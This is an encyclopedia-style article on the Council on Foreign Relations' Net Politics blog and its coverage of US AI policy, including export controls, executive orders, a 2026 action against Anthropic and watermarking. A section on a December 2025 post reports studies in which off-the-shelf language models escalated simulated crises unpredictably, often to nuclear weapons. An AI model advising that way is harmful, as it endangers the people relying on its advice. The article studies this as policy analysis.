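# Net Politics, the Council on Foreign Relations technology blog, and its commentary on AI governance

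## The blog, its authors and its weekly roundup

Net Politics is a blog on technology and foreign policy that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, launched in October 2014. It first covered cybersecurity, internet governance, digital trade and privacy, and later added artificial intelligence (AI). Some posts were signed arguments or explainers, and most of the others were issues of *Cyber Week in Review*, a weekly roundup of technology news. The roundup stopped in December 2024. The blog published six more posts over the next twelve months, five of them about AI, and is now effectively an archive.

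CFR, founded in 1921, is a membership organization, a think tank and the publisher of the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Its experts, whom it calls fellows, write under their own names. According to its *Funding* page, CFR "takes no positions on matters of policy". A post on export controls therefore gives its author's view, not CFR's, and two posts can contradict each other.

Some of the technology companies that the blog covers pay dues to CFR. CFR's *Corporate Members* (2026), current to July 23, 2026, lists Microsoft and NVIDIA. The version online in March 2026 also listed TikTok, Qualcomm and Salesforce. TikTok and Qualcomm were both subjects of the last roundup, though a 2026 list doesn't prove that they were members in 2024. In return for their dues, companies get off-the-record exchanges with policymakers and experts, including CFR's own fellows, according to CFR's *Corporate Membership*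 page.

The sums are small compared with the rest of CFR's income. CFR's *Letter From the Chair* puts the Corporate Program's revenue at $6.5 million for fiscal 2025. According to CFR's funding page, corporate dues and related income make up 7 percent of its funding, and restricted corporate grants another 1 percent. The research arm, the David Rockefeller Studies Program, gets 59 percent of its money from the endowment and 4 percent from corporate grants. CFR says it accepts no corporate funding for individual research projects and that donors may not direct the outcome of research.

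Individuals from the industry also give to CFR. CFR's *Donor Listing 2024–25* (2025) includes Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among the Studies Program's donors, but no large American technology company. Two current Google executives gave to CFR's general Annual Fund: Ruth Porat gave between $50,000 and $99,999, and James Manyika between $10,000 and $24,999. None of this links a donor to a particular post. The lists also don't show how much NVIDIA pays CFR, whose fellows argue over who may buy NVIDIA's chips.

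### From power grids to AI

Adam Segal, who directs CFR's Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program, started the blog. CFR dates the first post, also titled *Net Politics*, to October 21, 2014. In it, Segal described "a new age of conflict in and through cyberspace". He wrote that states and criminals might be able to shut down power and financial networks, that companies and governments were struggling over the data people generate, and that nobody had settled who should govern the internet. He thought the usual picture of a "digital cold war" between defenders of private and technical governance and advocates of state control was too simple, because many countries moved between the camps depending on the issue.

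CFR's launch announcement, *New Blog, Net Politics, Decodes Internet Governance and Cybersecurity*, mentions early posts on whether the United States could hack into China's power grid, the costs and benefits of cyberattacks, and a recent conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. It also promised weekly news roundups and interviews, starting with Fadi Chehadé, who ran the body that manages internet domain names, and Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman. Net Politics joined seventeen other CFR blogs.

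A few posts credited to "Guest Blogger for Net Politics" are older than the blog. CFR dates Rob Sheldon's series on U.S.-Japan cyber cooperation to October 2013. Segal was already writing about China and cybersecurity on another CFR blog, Asia Unbound, and CFR probably moved the guest posts from there.

Neither Segal's post nor the launch announcement mentions AI. It is hard to tell exactly when AI became a regular subject, but it was one by 2024. The archive of CFR's *Net Politics* has 24 items from March 29 to September 6 of that year, 19 of which are roundups. Three of the five signed posts concern AI or fakes made with it: one on labelling and verifying content, one on a deepfake of Kamala Harris and one on how to govern AI with existing institutions.

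### Who wrote for it

Segal was the lead author at the start. By 2024, most of the regular writing came from Kat Duffy, CFR's senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy, and Kyle Fendorf, a research associate (a junior staff member who works with the fellows). CFR lists 179 items under Fendorf's name. Of the first ten displayed, seven are roundups and two are updates to the Cyber Operations Tracker, CFR's database of state-sponsored cyberattacks. Another junior colleague, Zoë Moore, wrote a December 2024 post with Segal on what might happen to TikTok.

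The blog's other important writers on AI contributed only occasionally. Michael Horowitz, a senior fellow, explained the Biden administration's last chip export rules and Donald Trump's first AI executive order of the new term in two posts eleven days apart in January 2025. The biographical note to Plumb and Horowitz's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* lists him as a former deputy assistant secretary of defense and the current director of Perry World House, an institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist, wrote with Maximilian Hippold about federal agencies' use of AI in August 2025. Catherine Powell, a law professor, wrote the post on the Harris deepfake.

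Segal had hoped to "introduce some of the best new voices", and for years outside contributors wrote a large share of the signed posts under a collective byline, "Guest Blogger for Net Politics". That byline appears on four of six consecutive entries that CFR lists between October 28 and November 18, 2020; Segal wrote the other two with junior staff. The archive shows no author for four of the five signed posts from spring and summer 2024, presumably because guests wrote them, so a reader has to open each one to find the author's name.

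### The roundup

The roundup began as a quick list with a bit of attitude. *Cyber Week in Review* for October 28, 2016 (Segal, 2016) has four numbered items on stories "you may have missed", none of them about AI: the attack on Dyn, an internet infrastructure company; remarks about the attack by the US director of national intelligence at a CFR event; a lawsuit against a data-transfer agreement between the EU and the United States; and a Belgian fine for Microsoft. The lawsuit item opens "Well that was fast." When a Chinese webcam maker blamed users for not changing their passwords, Segal noted that the passwords often couldn't be changed, and went on to say what "the real issue" was.

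By late 2024 the roundup had dropped the numbers and most of the jokes. Each issue had five items, each a paragraph under its own headline. The issue of December 20, 2024 runs to roughly 1,100 words, about twice the length of the 2016 one. The change is smaller than it looks, because Segal's items were already paragraphs and in both periods the authors mixed judgments into the news without labeling them.

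The roundup's bylines changed more than its format. Segal's name is on the 2016 issue, and CFR's *Adam Segal* page lists every roundup from December 9, 2022 to April 14, 2023 under Segal alone. The page lists one more after that, from August 8, 2024, which Segal shared with Fendorf. Duffy and Fendorf signed the other eighteen roundups from March to September 2024. Segal may not have drafted every issue with a sole byline, since research associates often do such work uncredited, but from 2024 at least, the bylines named other contributors. After June 14, 2024, CFR published a *Cyber Month in Review* for June and another for July, then returned to weekly issues on August 8.

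### The issue of December 20, 2024

The final issue of *Cyber Week in Review* (Duffy and Fendorf, 2024) covered the Supreme Court's decision to hear TikTok's case, a ransomware attack on Namibia's state telecoms company, and a trial between the chip firms Arm and Qualcomm. The other two items, which take up a little under half of the text, were about AI.

The longer one covers the final report of the House of Representatives' bipartisan task force on AI. Duffy and Fendorf report that the task force released a road map for Congress but endorsed no bill, and that its chair, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the report "the beginning of the conversation". They add that an earlier Senate road map had called for nearly $32 billion in research funding. They also judge that the report has few specific details, and that it marks a turn away from a general AI law like the EU's and toward separate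 rules for each sector. They think some of its findings might survive into the Trump administration, because David Sacks, the incoming White House adviser on AI, had signalled openness to working with the task force.

A longer analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025), provides a check on these judgements. It counted 66 findings and 85 recommendations, but many of the recommendations are broad, so "few specific details" is harsh but defensible. The task force made two brief recommendations on privacy, and it deliberately held back from recommending legislation on intellectual property while lawsuits were pending. The sectoral reading is better supported, since the task force wanted the regulators of each field to have the money and knowledge to deal with AI there. Kudrin and colleagues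 were more doubtful than the roundup about the prospects under Trump. They pointed out that Sacks had long argued for less regulation, and thought it unclear whether the report would shape anything Congress did.

Duffy and Fendorf also did not mention whether Congress should override state AI laws, a question to which the task force gave a whole section. The task force set out several ways Congress could do so and recommended a study. A paragraph of under 300 words has to omit something, but a reader who relied on the roundup would not have known that the report covered the question.

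Some details are wrong or doubtful. Duffy and Fendorf give the report 253 pages, where Kudrin and colleagues give 273. The difference could be a typing error, or one count may leave out front matter or appendices. Duffy and Fendorf say House leaders launched the task force in March 2024, but the leaders announced it on February 20, and Kudrin and colleagues quoted one of its members, Don Beyer, on its aims that same month. The co-chair, Ted Lieu, appears as "Ted Liu". The TikTok item puts the January 10 hearing seven days before the deadline for a sale, but the deadline was January 19, nine days after the hearing. These are mistakes of haste, and none changes the meaning of an item.

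The second AI item contains a worse error. It covers an inventory of federal agencies' uses of AI by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees federal spending and management. Duffy and Fendorf report that the list had grown from 710 uses to 1,757 in a year, across 37 agencies, and that it omitted national security systems. Several agencies, including the Departments of Justice and Transportation, had not taken part. They then write that OMB now required agencies to disclose uses that affect people's rights or safety, and "to terminate those use cases or apply for a relevant extension". Taken literally, this means that every such use had to end unless the agency got more time. Under M-24-10, the memo they cite, agencies had to put minimum safeguards in place by December 1, 2024, and stop only the uses that still lacked them, unless they had an extension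 or a waiver.

The item's only interpretation is that the inventory "demonstrates the increasing adoption of AI". Adoption surely was increasing, and the count is a reasonable sign of that, but it is a poor measure of how fast. It rose about two and a half times in a year when, as the same paragraph mentions, OMB had changed the reporting rules, and Duffy and Fendorf don't connect the two. Some of the increase may be agencies listing things they were already doing. Even so, 1,757 is too low as a total, because it leaves out some agencies as well as military and intelligence systems.

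### How much of the roundup was about AI

One issue with two AI items out of five could be a fluke. The index of CFR's *Net Politics* summarizes each issue in one line, with one headline per item, so the AI items can be counted across issues. The eleven issues from October 4 to December 20, 2024 (none came out in Thanksgiving week) had 55 headlines. A headline counts only if it contains the word "AI". The last column of the table lists the borderline cases.

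| Issue (2024) | Headlines with the word "AI" | Borderline headlines |
|---|---|---|
| October 4 | Governor Newsom's veto of a California AI bill; Microsoft's payments to publishers for AI content | |
| October 11 | Study of trust in AI-labelled advertisements | |
| October 18 | OpenAI's report on election misinformation; a pro-Trump AI influence campaign | |
| October 25 | National Security Memorandum on AI | UK inquiry into Google and Anthropic |
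| November 1 | | Changes to GitHub's Copilot |
| November 8 | AI safety pact between Singapore and the UK | |
| November 15 | Department of Homeland Security's AI framework | |
| November 22 | AI safety meeting in the United States | |
| December 6 | | US semiconductor controls on China |
| December 13 | | Chinese investigation of Nvidia |
| December 20 | House task force report; federal AI inventories | |

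Eleven of the 55 headlines pass, or one in five. Adding Copilot, an AI product, makes twelve, and adding Anthropic, an AI company, makes thirteen, or 24 percent. If the contest over chips counts as part of AI policy, as many of CFR's fellows think it does, the last two headlines bring the total to fifteen, or 27 percent. By any of these counts, AI appeared in at least eight of the eleven issues, but most of the roundup was about hacking, spying, social media and the courts.

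The count gives a two-sentence mention the same weight as a long paragraph, and the eleven weeks it covers, at the end of an election year, may not be typical. The count is still a better guide than CFR's topic labels. In the *Net Politics* index, CFR labels the December 13 issue "Artificial Intelligence (AI)", though none of its headlines contain "AI", and the December 20 issue "Cybersecurity", though two of its headlines do.

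### How it stopped

Duffy and Fendorf opened the December 20 issue with a notice that the roundup would be on hiatus "until early 2025". It almost certainly never returned. The index, as it stood in December 2025, has no later issue, and no roundup appears among the titled entries in CFR's lists of everything it published in 2025 and in 2026 up to July 24. Some entries in those lists have no title, so the lists alone would not be conclusive.

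CFR gave no reason in the index or the archive. The program may have been short of staff. Segal and Fendorf's update to the Cyber Operations Tracker for the second quarter of 2024 came out on February 20, 2025, nearly eight months after the quarter ended, while the update for the last quarter of 2023 took less than three months. This is a guess from two dates, and a change of priorities would explain them equally well.

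Nothing on CFR's lists looks like a direct replacement for the weekly roundup of five technology stories with a view on each. Since late February 2025, "CFR Editors" have frequently published short news items, at first under titles ending "and Other Headlines of the Day". The series covers all of foreign policy and includes AI when it is big news, as when Trump announced his AI plans in July 2025.

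Signed posts continued until at least December 2025. CFR lists six for that year. The first five were two by Horowitz in January, one by Varun Sivaram in February on data centers and electricity, the tracker update, and one by Elbaum and Hippold in August. The sixth, CFR's *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025), appeared on December 2 and discusses how the Pentagon should handle both hype and alarm about AI. No later post has surfaced. In May 2026 the archive held 1,207 items.

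CFR's writers stopped covering AI on this blog but still do so elsewhere on the CFR site. The *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program* page now lists AI governance among the program's main concerns. CFR's *Digital Policy* page, for instance, includes a July 2026 "Expert Take" article by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Duffy on how to design an American AI regulator.

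## US executive orders and export controls

Between October 2023 and January 2025, Net Politics covered four major US measures on AI, each within four days of its release: Joe Biden's executive order, his national security memorandum, his last export controls on chips, and Donald Trump's first AI order of his second term. The last two came out in Biden's final week in office and Trump's first week back, so the writers had to guess which policies would survive. CFR's fellows later addressed the same questions outside the blog.

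### Biden's order and the national security memorandum

Duffy led the November 3, 2023 roundup with Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed on October 30. Duffy reported that the order required developers of the most advanced models to run safety tests and share the results with the government, under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The order also directed departments to find ways to reduce algorithmic discrimination in housing, federal benefits and criminal justice, and it set up a system for reporting unsafe uses of AI in healthcare. Researchers and students would get data and grants through a new National AI Research Resource.

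The item describes the order without judging it. It slightly overstates the testing rule, because the order required companies to report their models' safety test results, which is a weaker duty than having to run the tests.

The memorandum followed on October 24, 2024, and covered AI in military and intelligence systems, which the rules for civilian agencies mostly left out. It prohibited some uses, set conditions for others, and called for protecting chip supply chains, gathering more intelligence on adversaries' AI and letting in more skilled immigrants. Duffy and Fendorf called it "a critical tool" for balancing innovation with rights and democratic values, because so much of this work is classified and some of it is very risky. They also called it the government's first guidance on AI risk in national security systems. It was the first to apply across the whole government, but the Pentagon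 had adopted its own AI principles in 2020. With the election less than two weeks away, they thought the memorandum's status under Trump was unclear, and noted that he had promised to repeal the 2023 order.

### The diffusion rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule. It set worldwide controls on exports of advanced AI chips and of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. Horowitz explained the rule the same afternoon in CFR's *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025).

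The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners were mostly exempt. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect a refusal. All other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, fell into a middle group with caps. The table gives the limits as Horowitz described them, measured in NVIDIA H100 chips.

| Buyer | What the rule allowed |
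|---|---|
| Small orders from outside the embargoed countries | Up to 1,700 chips, which didn't count toward a country's cap |
| Company from the United States or a close ally, with approved security | Any number of chips. American companies had to keep at least 50 percent of their AI computing power at home, at least 75 percent at home and in close allies together, and at most 7 percent in any other single country |
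| Company from the middle group, with approved security | Up to 320,000 chips over two years |
| Middle-group country without an approved company | Up to 50,000 chips |

The rule let each buyer outside the embargoed countries import 1,700 chips a year. Horowitz wrote that "all countries" outside that group could import the 1,700 chips, which suggests a single, far smaller allowance for each country. The larger caps were meant to let a country train models about twelve months behind the leading ones.

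The cloud provisions addressed what Horowitz called "arguably a loophole". Chinese companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner, could not buy the best American chips, but they could legally rent time on them in Southeast Asia or the Middle East. Companies would also need a license to export the weights of any closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Open models were exempt, and the threshold would rise as they improved, because controlling a closed model makes little sense once anyone can download an equally good open one.

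Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, objected that the caps would give most of the world's markets to Huawei and other subsidized Chinese firms. Horowitz countered with the view that Huawei had struggled to make high-performance AI chips in quantity. The chip industry's trade association complained of too little consultation and bad timing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expected that his company could meet the security standards.

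Horowitz thought the rule's future depended on whether Trump's officials, particularly David Sacks, saw it as a way to hold back China or as a burden on American companies. He added that they might keep the cloud provisions even if they dropped the rest. He was listing possibilities more than forecasting, and the administration came to see the rule as a burden. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the dozens of countries in the middle group.

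Commerce also dropped the cloud provisions, but warned that older catch-all rules could apply to sellers who knew their chips would train AI for dangerous uses. The 2022 and 2023 chip controls on China stayed in force, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

The administration later loosened the controls on China as well. In December 2025 Trump announced that it would license sales of NVIDIA's H200 chip there. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* counters that strict controls may not work and that they shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. That argument depends on how close AI is to surpassing people. Six months after the H200 decision, the administration treated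 two American models as too dangerous for any foreigner to use.

### Trump's first order and the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and three days later signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The administration argued that Biden's order had burdened American companies enough to threaten their lead, and that parts of it reflected ideological bias. In CFR's *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* (2025), Horowitz thought the repeal itself had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden gave them.

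That holds for one-off tasks, but Horowitz didn't mention the companies' continuing duty to report safety tests, which ended with the order. In *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, Americans for Responsible Innovation also expected some of the order's products to survive, but considered three categories of work more vulnerable.

Horowitz also misread a deadline. Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to begin at once, and set a 180-day deadline for writing an AI action plan. Horowitz described a 180-day review and left out the plan, which became the administration's main statement on AI.

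Horowitz described three things Trump might do with Biden's policies: keep those that supported American leadership and remove the burdens, repeal everything and start over, or repeal without replacing. For civilian agencies, the outcome was closest to the first. In April 2025 OMB replaced its main memo on agencies' use of AI but kept special safeguards for risky uses. The Federation of American Scientists describes a shift from "rights- and safety-impacting" uses to "high-impact" ones, and warns that protections could vary between agencies. Horowitz had expected such variation only if Trump repealed the old policies without replacing them.

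Horowitz thought Trump might keep Biden's national security memorandum "in large part". Trump signed his own memorandum on June 5, 2026, more than sixteen months after taking office. One clause, quoted in a summary from Fudan University, requires contracts to ensure that no company can "disable or degrade" an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. According to the same summary, a CFR analysis linked the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

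The order did not mention the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested advanced models. Horowitz cited research in favor of strengthening the institute. The administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

The Action Plan, released on July 23, 2025, has twenty-eight pages and more than ninety recommendations intended to sell more American AI abroad, build data centers faster and cut red tape. Trump said it would help the country "win at AI, while dismantling regulatory barriers". *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*, published outside the blog, collects responses of a few paragraphs each from seven fellows, including Brandt and Duffy.

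They disagreed most clearly about risk. Sebastian Mallaby wrote that Biden had balanced staying ahead of China, spreading AI through the economy and limiting its dangers. In his view, Trump was pursuing the first two aims at the expense of the third. His main evidence was the plan's support for open models, which bad actors can also download, although he conceded that Biden had avoided restricting them too. Horowitz welcomed the support for open models and saw it, along with the plan's testing of advanced models and spending on biosecurity, as part of a bipartisan approach. He worried more that nobody would pay for the plan, since it often specified no funding and the administration was cutting science budgets elsewhere.

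Both have a point, because the plan provides for testing but doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. Jessica Brandt noticed this gap, writing that the leading companies had promised to hold back dangerous models until they had sufficient safeguards, but nobody had agreed what counted as sufficient or who would decide. Erin Dumbacher wanted some limits set in advance, such as a ban on AI in strategic early warning and restrictions on how chatbots could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

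On policy abroad, Jonathan Hillman liked the proposal to export complete packages of American hardware, software, training and financing, since Huawei wins customers with similar packages. He wanted fewer agencies involved and more focus on emerging markets. Duffy also supported the packages but thought the plan's tone would hurt sales, because it treated even allies as markets to capture. The State Department had just fired many of the people who understood technology. Rush Doshi pointed out that the plan called for denying adversaries American computing power shortly after the administration had reversed its ban on selling NVIDIA's H20 chip to China, and he asked whether that sale was a single exception or the start of a more permissive policy. The H200 decision five months later suggests that policy was becoming more permissive.

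### What agencies did with their orders

Both presidents told agencies to use more AI. In August 2025, Elbaum and Hippold examined the results at the Justice Department in CFR's *AI in the Federal Government*. The department was missing from the December 2024 inventory when the roundup covered it, but had since reported 240 AI systems. They estimated that these served only 100 to 110 distinct purposes. Fewer than 5 percent of the systems were available across the department, and almost 70 percent belonged to a single bureau. The department had twelve systems for reading license plates and nine for transcribing audio and video. An FBI analyst reviewing the evidence in one case might need seven tools, and would often have to reformat data by hand between them.

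The post recommended faster purchasing that the whole department can see, and redesigning whole workflows instead of buying a tool for each task. Its account of the duplication is convincing, but it doesn't estimate the cost. It also treats barriers between bureaus almost entirely as a waste of time. Twelve separate license-plate systems are inefficient, but a single one would let every bureau follow a driver's movements more easily, and the post doesn't discuss what safeguards that would need. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had since sped up, though a few large agencies still accounted for most of it.

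Plumb and Horowitz argued that moving the Pentagon's AI office into its research and development branch would add bureaucracy and signal to the military that AI "isn't ready for prime time." Pentagon officials promised that the move would create no new layers of review.

*DoD's AI Balancing Act*, a December 2025 blog post, discusses how to judge the products themselves, warning against both vendors who claim their models can replace intelligence analysts right away and critics who exaggerate the dangers. Several studies had found that off-the-shelf language models, when asked to handle international crises, escalated unpredictably and often went as far as nuclear weapons. In response, the post cites its authors' own study, in which simple instructions such as "be cautious" significantly reduced the escalation. It concludes that purpose-built systems could do much better.

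That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study does show that the earlier results depended on how researchers set up the models. But if two words can change a model's advice about war that much, officials have a reason to worry about who writes the instructions. The authors' practical advice doesn't depend on this argument. They recommend that the Pentagon build its own team to test vendors' claims, introduce systems in stages and train senior officials to tell evidence from sales talk. They also named Anthropic among the Pentagon's important partners, less than three months before the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

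### The action against Anthropic

By mid-2026 the administration had moved partway back toward oversight, restoring in voluntary form some of the testing that had ended along with Biden's order. On June 2 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to thirty days before releasing them to trusted partners, so it could check what the models could do in a cyberattack. An earlier draft had allowed ninety days, but Trump pulled it in May over concerns that the delay would help China.

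In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren and Vinh Nguyen both welcomed the order but had different reservations. Ferren expected companies to cooperate, if only to avoid stricter rules later, but doubted that the delay would help defenders much, because finding software flaws is often easier than getting water plants and school districts to fix them, and the government had cut its own cybersecurity staff. Nguyen thought the hardest part would be deciding which models to cover, since a model that looks harmless by itself can become dangerous once connected to other software. Nguyen was also more hopeful than Ferren that the two sides would learn from each other.

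Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreigner, anywhere, could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licensing requirement on one company without a new published rule. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, and some of its own staff were foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the letter the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, and reports that Anthropic had already given the government a preview of the model.

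Officials gave more than one reason for the export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to weaknesses in Fable 5. The weaknesses were jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Anthropic replied that they were minor and that rival models had them too, DW reported. The two reasons are compatible, since a jailbreak could help a foreign spy, but a risk of diversion would justify controls even if the company had behaved well.

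In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after eighteen days.

While the ban was still in force, CFR's president, Michael Froman, listed three rival explanations for it in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026): the jailbreaks, the quarrel with the Pentagon, and Anthropic's sharing of a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company. He thinks which explanation is correct matters less than the lack of any comprehensive federal law on AI. Without one, officials have to use export controls and supply-chain designations for purposes they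 weren't designed for, and companies can't know what to expect.

The diffusion rule would have filled only part of that gap. It had published thresholds and country groups, which a letter to one company lacks, but it controlled copies of a model's weights, not foreigners' use of a model over the internet.

Froman also argues that some customers abroad might choose weaker models of their own, or open models, which are mostly Chinese. Washington, like Hillman, wants these customers to build on American AI, but it had just shown that it could cut them off overnight. An eighteen-day cutoff is probably too short to drive many of them away, but long enough for them to start looking for a backup. Froman thought it was settled that the government, not the companies, would decide when a model was too dangerous, but within about three months Trump had signed a document that left much of that judgment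 to the companies.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Meta and xAI signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It recommends four layers of controls and audits, including independent evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect".

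Connor Martin, a CFR fellow, responded two days later in CFR's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Martin used to be deputy director of the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, that committee's agreements with companies to reduce risks must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Martin holds the accord to the same standard and finds that it fails. The signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, so no one can verify a breach. They use "will" only to promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Martin thinks even that promise may matter, because Trump's signature could suggest that antitrust officials will let rival companies work together on safety.

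Martin considers the wording a symptom of a larger problem, which is money. Making models safer takes staff and computing power that a company could use to make them more capable, and customers pay for capability. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025. Martin expects companies to slow down only when safety failures cost them more than racing ahead earns them. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) makes the related complaint that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

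The comparison with investment reviews is a little unfair to the accord. Martin's old committee could insist on "shall" because companies needed its approval for a deal, and the White House had no such approval to withhold. It did have some leverage, since Commerce had shown in June that it could take a company's best models off the market with a letter. That threat may make the signers take their promises more seriously than the wording requires. But the accord sets no penalty for breaking a promise, so a company can't tell which failure would bring another letter.

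Ferren thought fear of stricter rules would make companies cooperate with testing, while Nguyen put more weight on trust between companies and the government. Martin is more critical of voluntary promises than either of them, because a company can cooperate with every test and still spend most of its money on the AI race. Froman wants legislation, which could define failures and their consequences in advance, though he expects it to be difficult and slow.

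## Proposals for regulating AI and policing deepfakes

Two years before Froman called for a comprehensive federal law on AI, two guest authors argued on Net Politics that agencies could regulate most AI with their existing powers. Two other posts from 2024 dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. One was about how much invisible markings could help people recognize deepfakes, and the other was about whether the public could rely on social media companies to police them.

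### Using existing regulators

Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels, who both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote CFR's *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, a post published on August 20, 2024. It starts from the premise that AI systems "are just tools". Most fields where people would use them already have a federal regulator, whose powers usually apply whatever technology is involved. Corrigan and Daniels wanted each agency to work out which of its powers cover AI, start making rules under them, and ask Congress only for what was missing. They thought this would be faster than waiting for a divided Congress, and that it would be easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about aviation and every other industry.

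The main rival idea was a new agency. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that build powerful general-purpose models. Supporters of a new agency argue that a technology with so many uses needs a regulator with a broad remit.

Aviation best supports Corrigan and Daniels's argument. Suppose a manufacturer adds machine learning to an airliner's flight management system, and the system responds badly to unusual weather. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and licenses commercial pilots, so it could refuse to certify the system or require extra pilot training. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the post, found that the FAA probably needs no new powers to do this.

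The FAA needs new methods for checking software that uses machine learning. Its current checks assume "repeatable and deterministic results", which machine learning often doesn't give, and the agency seems to lack the experts to rewrite them. The study also discusses the Boeing 737 Max, whose automated flight controls played a direct role in two fatal crashes. The FAA had full authority over that aircraft, so legal authority alone isn't enough to ensure safety.

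A general-purpose chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon is a harder case, because no agency certifies chatbots. Corrigan and colleagues concede that some chatbots "may not fall neatly under the jurisdiction of any particular agency", and the post mentions in one sentence that Congress may need to pass new laws for such cases. That is a large exception, since general-purpose models were the main target of the Blumenthal-Hawley plan. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models relied on an existing power, but they ended up cutting off Americans' access too.

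The most serious objection to the post concerns the courts. In June 2024, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended Chevron deference, the doctrine under which judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Bullock (2024) had warned in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* that such a ruling would dramatically affect agencies' ability to regulate in several important areas. On the day of the decision, the Center for AI Policy argued in *Supreme Court's Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* that existing regulators lacked the necessary authority and that Congress should expressly give it to a specialized AI safety regulator.

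Corrigan and Daniels thought the ruling made existing powers more attractive, because opponents could also challenge any new regulatory process in court. Their argument is convincing for aircraft, where the law is explicit, but much less so for chatbots, where an agency would have to stretch an old law and judges no longer have to accept the agency's interpretation.

But the alternative depends on Congress, and Corrigan and Daniels were right not to wait for it. In August 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* complained that not even a committee had acted on the Court's invitation to delegate powers clearly. Corrigan and Daniels's own plan depends on agencies reviewing their powers, and agencies also have a poor record. Trump ordered such reviews in 2019. The post mentions "some groups like" the Department of Health and Human Services that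 had completed one, but according to the Center for American Progress, that department appears to be the only one that responded in detail.

### Watermarks and the tiered defense

Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta, both of the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote *Beyond Watermarks*, which CFR published on May 8, 2024. The United States, the EU and China were all moving toward requiring developers to watermark AI-made content, and sixty-four countries were holding elections that year. Klyman and DiResta thought watermarks were worth having but too weak to be the main defense.

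To watermark an image, a developer changes its pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a detector can find. The developer can add the pattern afterward or train the model to include it in everything it makes. An audio watermark can be a series of sounds too high for people to hear. To watermark text, software picks a random subset of tokens (words and parts of words) and makes the model somewhat more likely to use them. A detector that knows the subset then counts how often those tokens appear. If the subset is half the vocabulary, about 100 tokens in a 200-token passage should belong to it by chance. A passage with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked model.

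A watermark detector can tell only whether a particular model made something, not whether any AI did. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, points out that developers can build detectors only for their own watermarks, so they would have to coordinate to detect them all.

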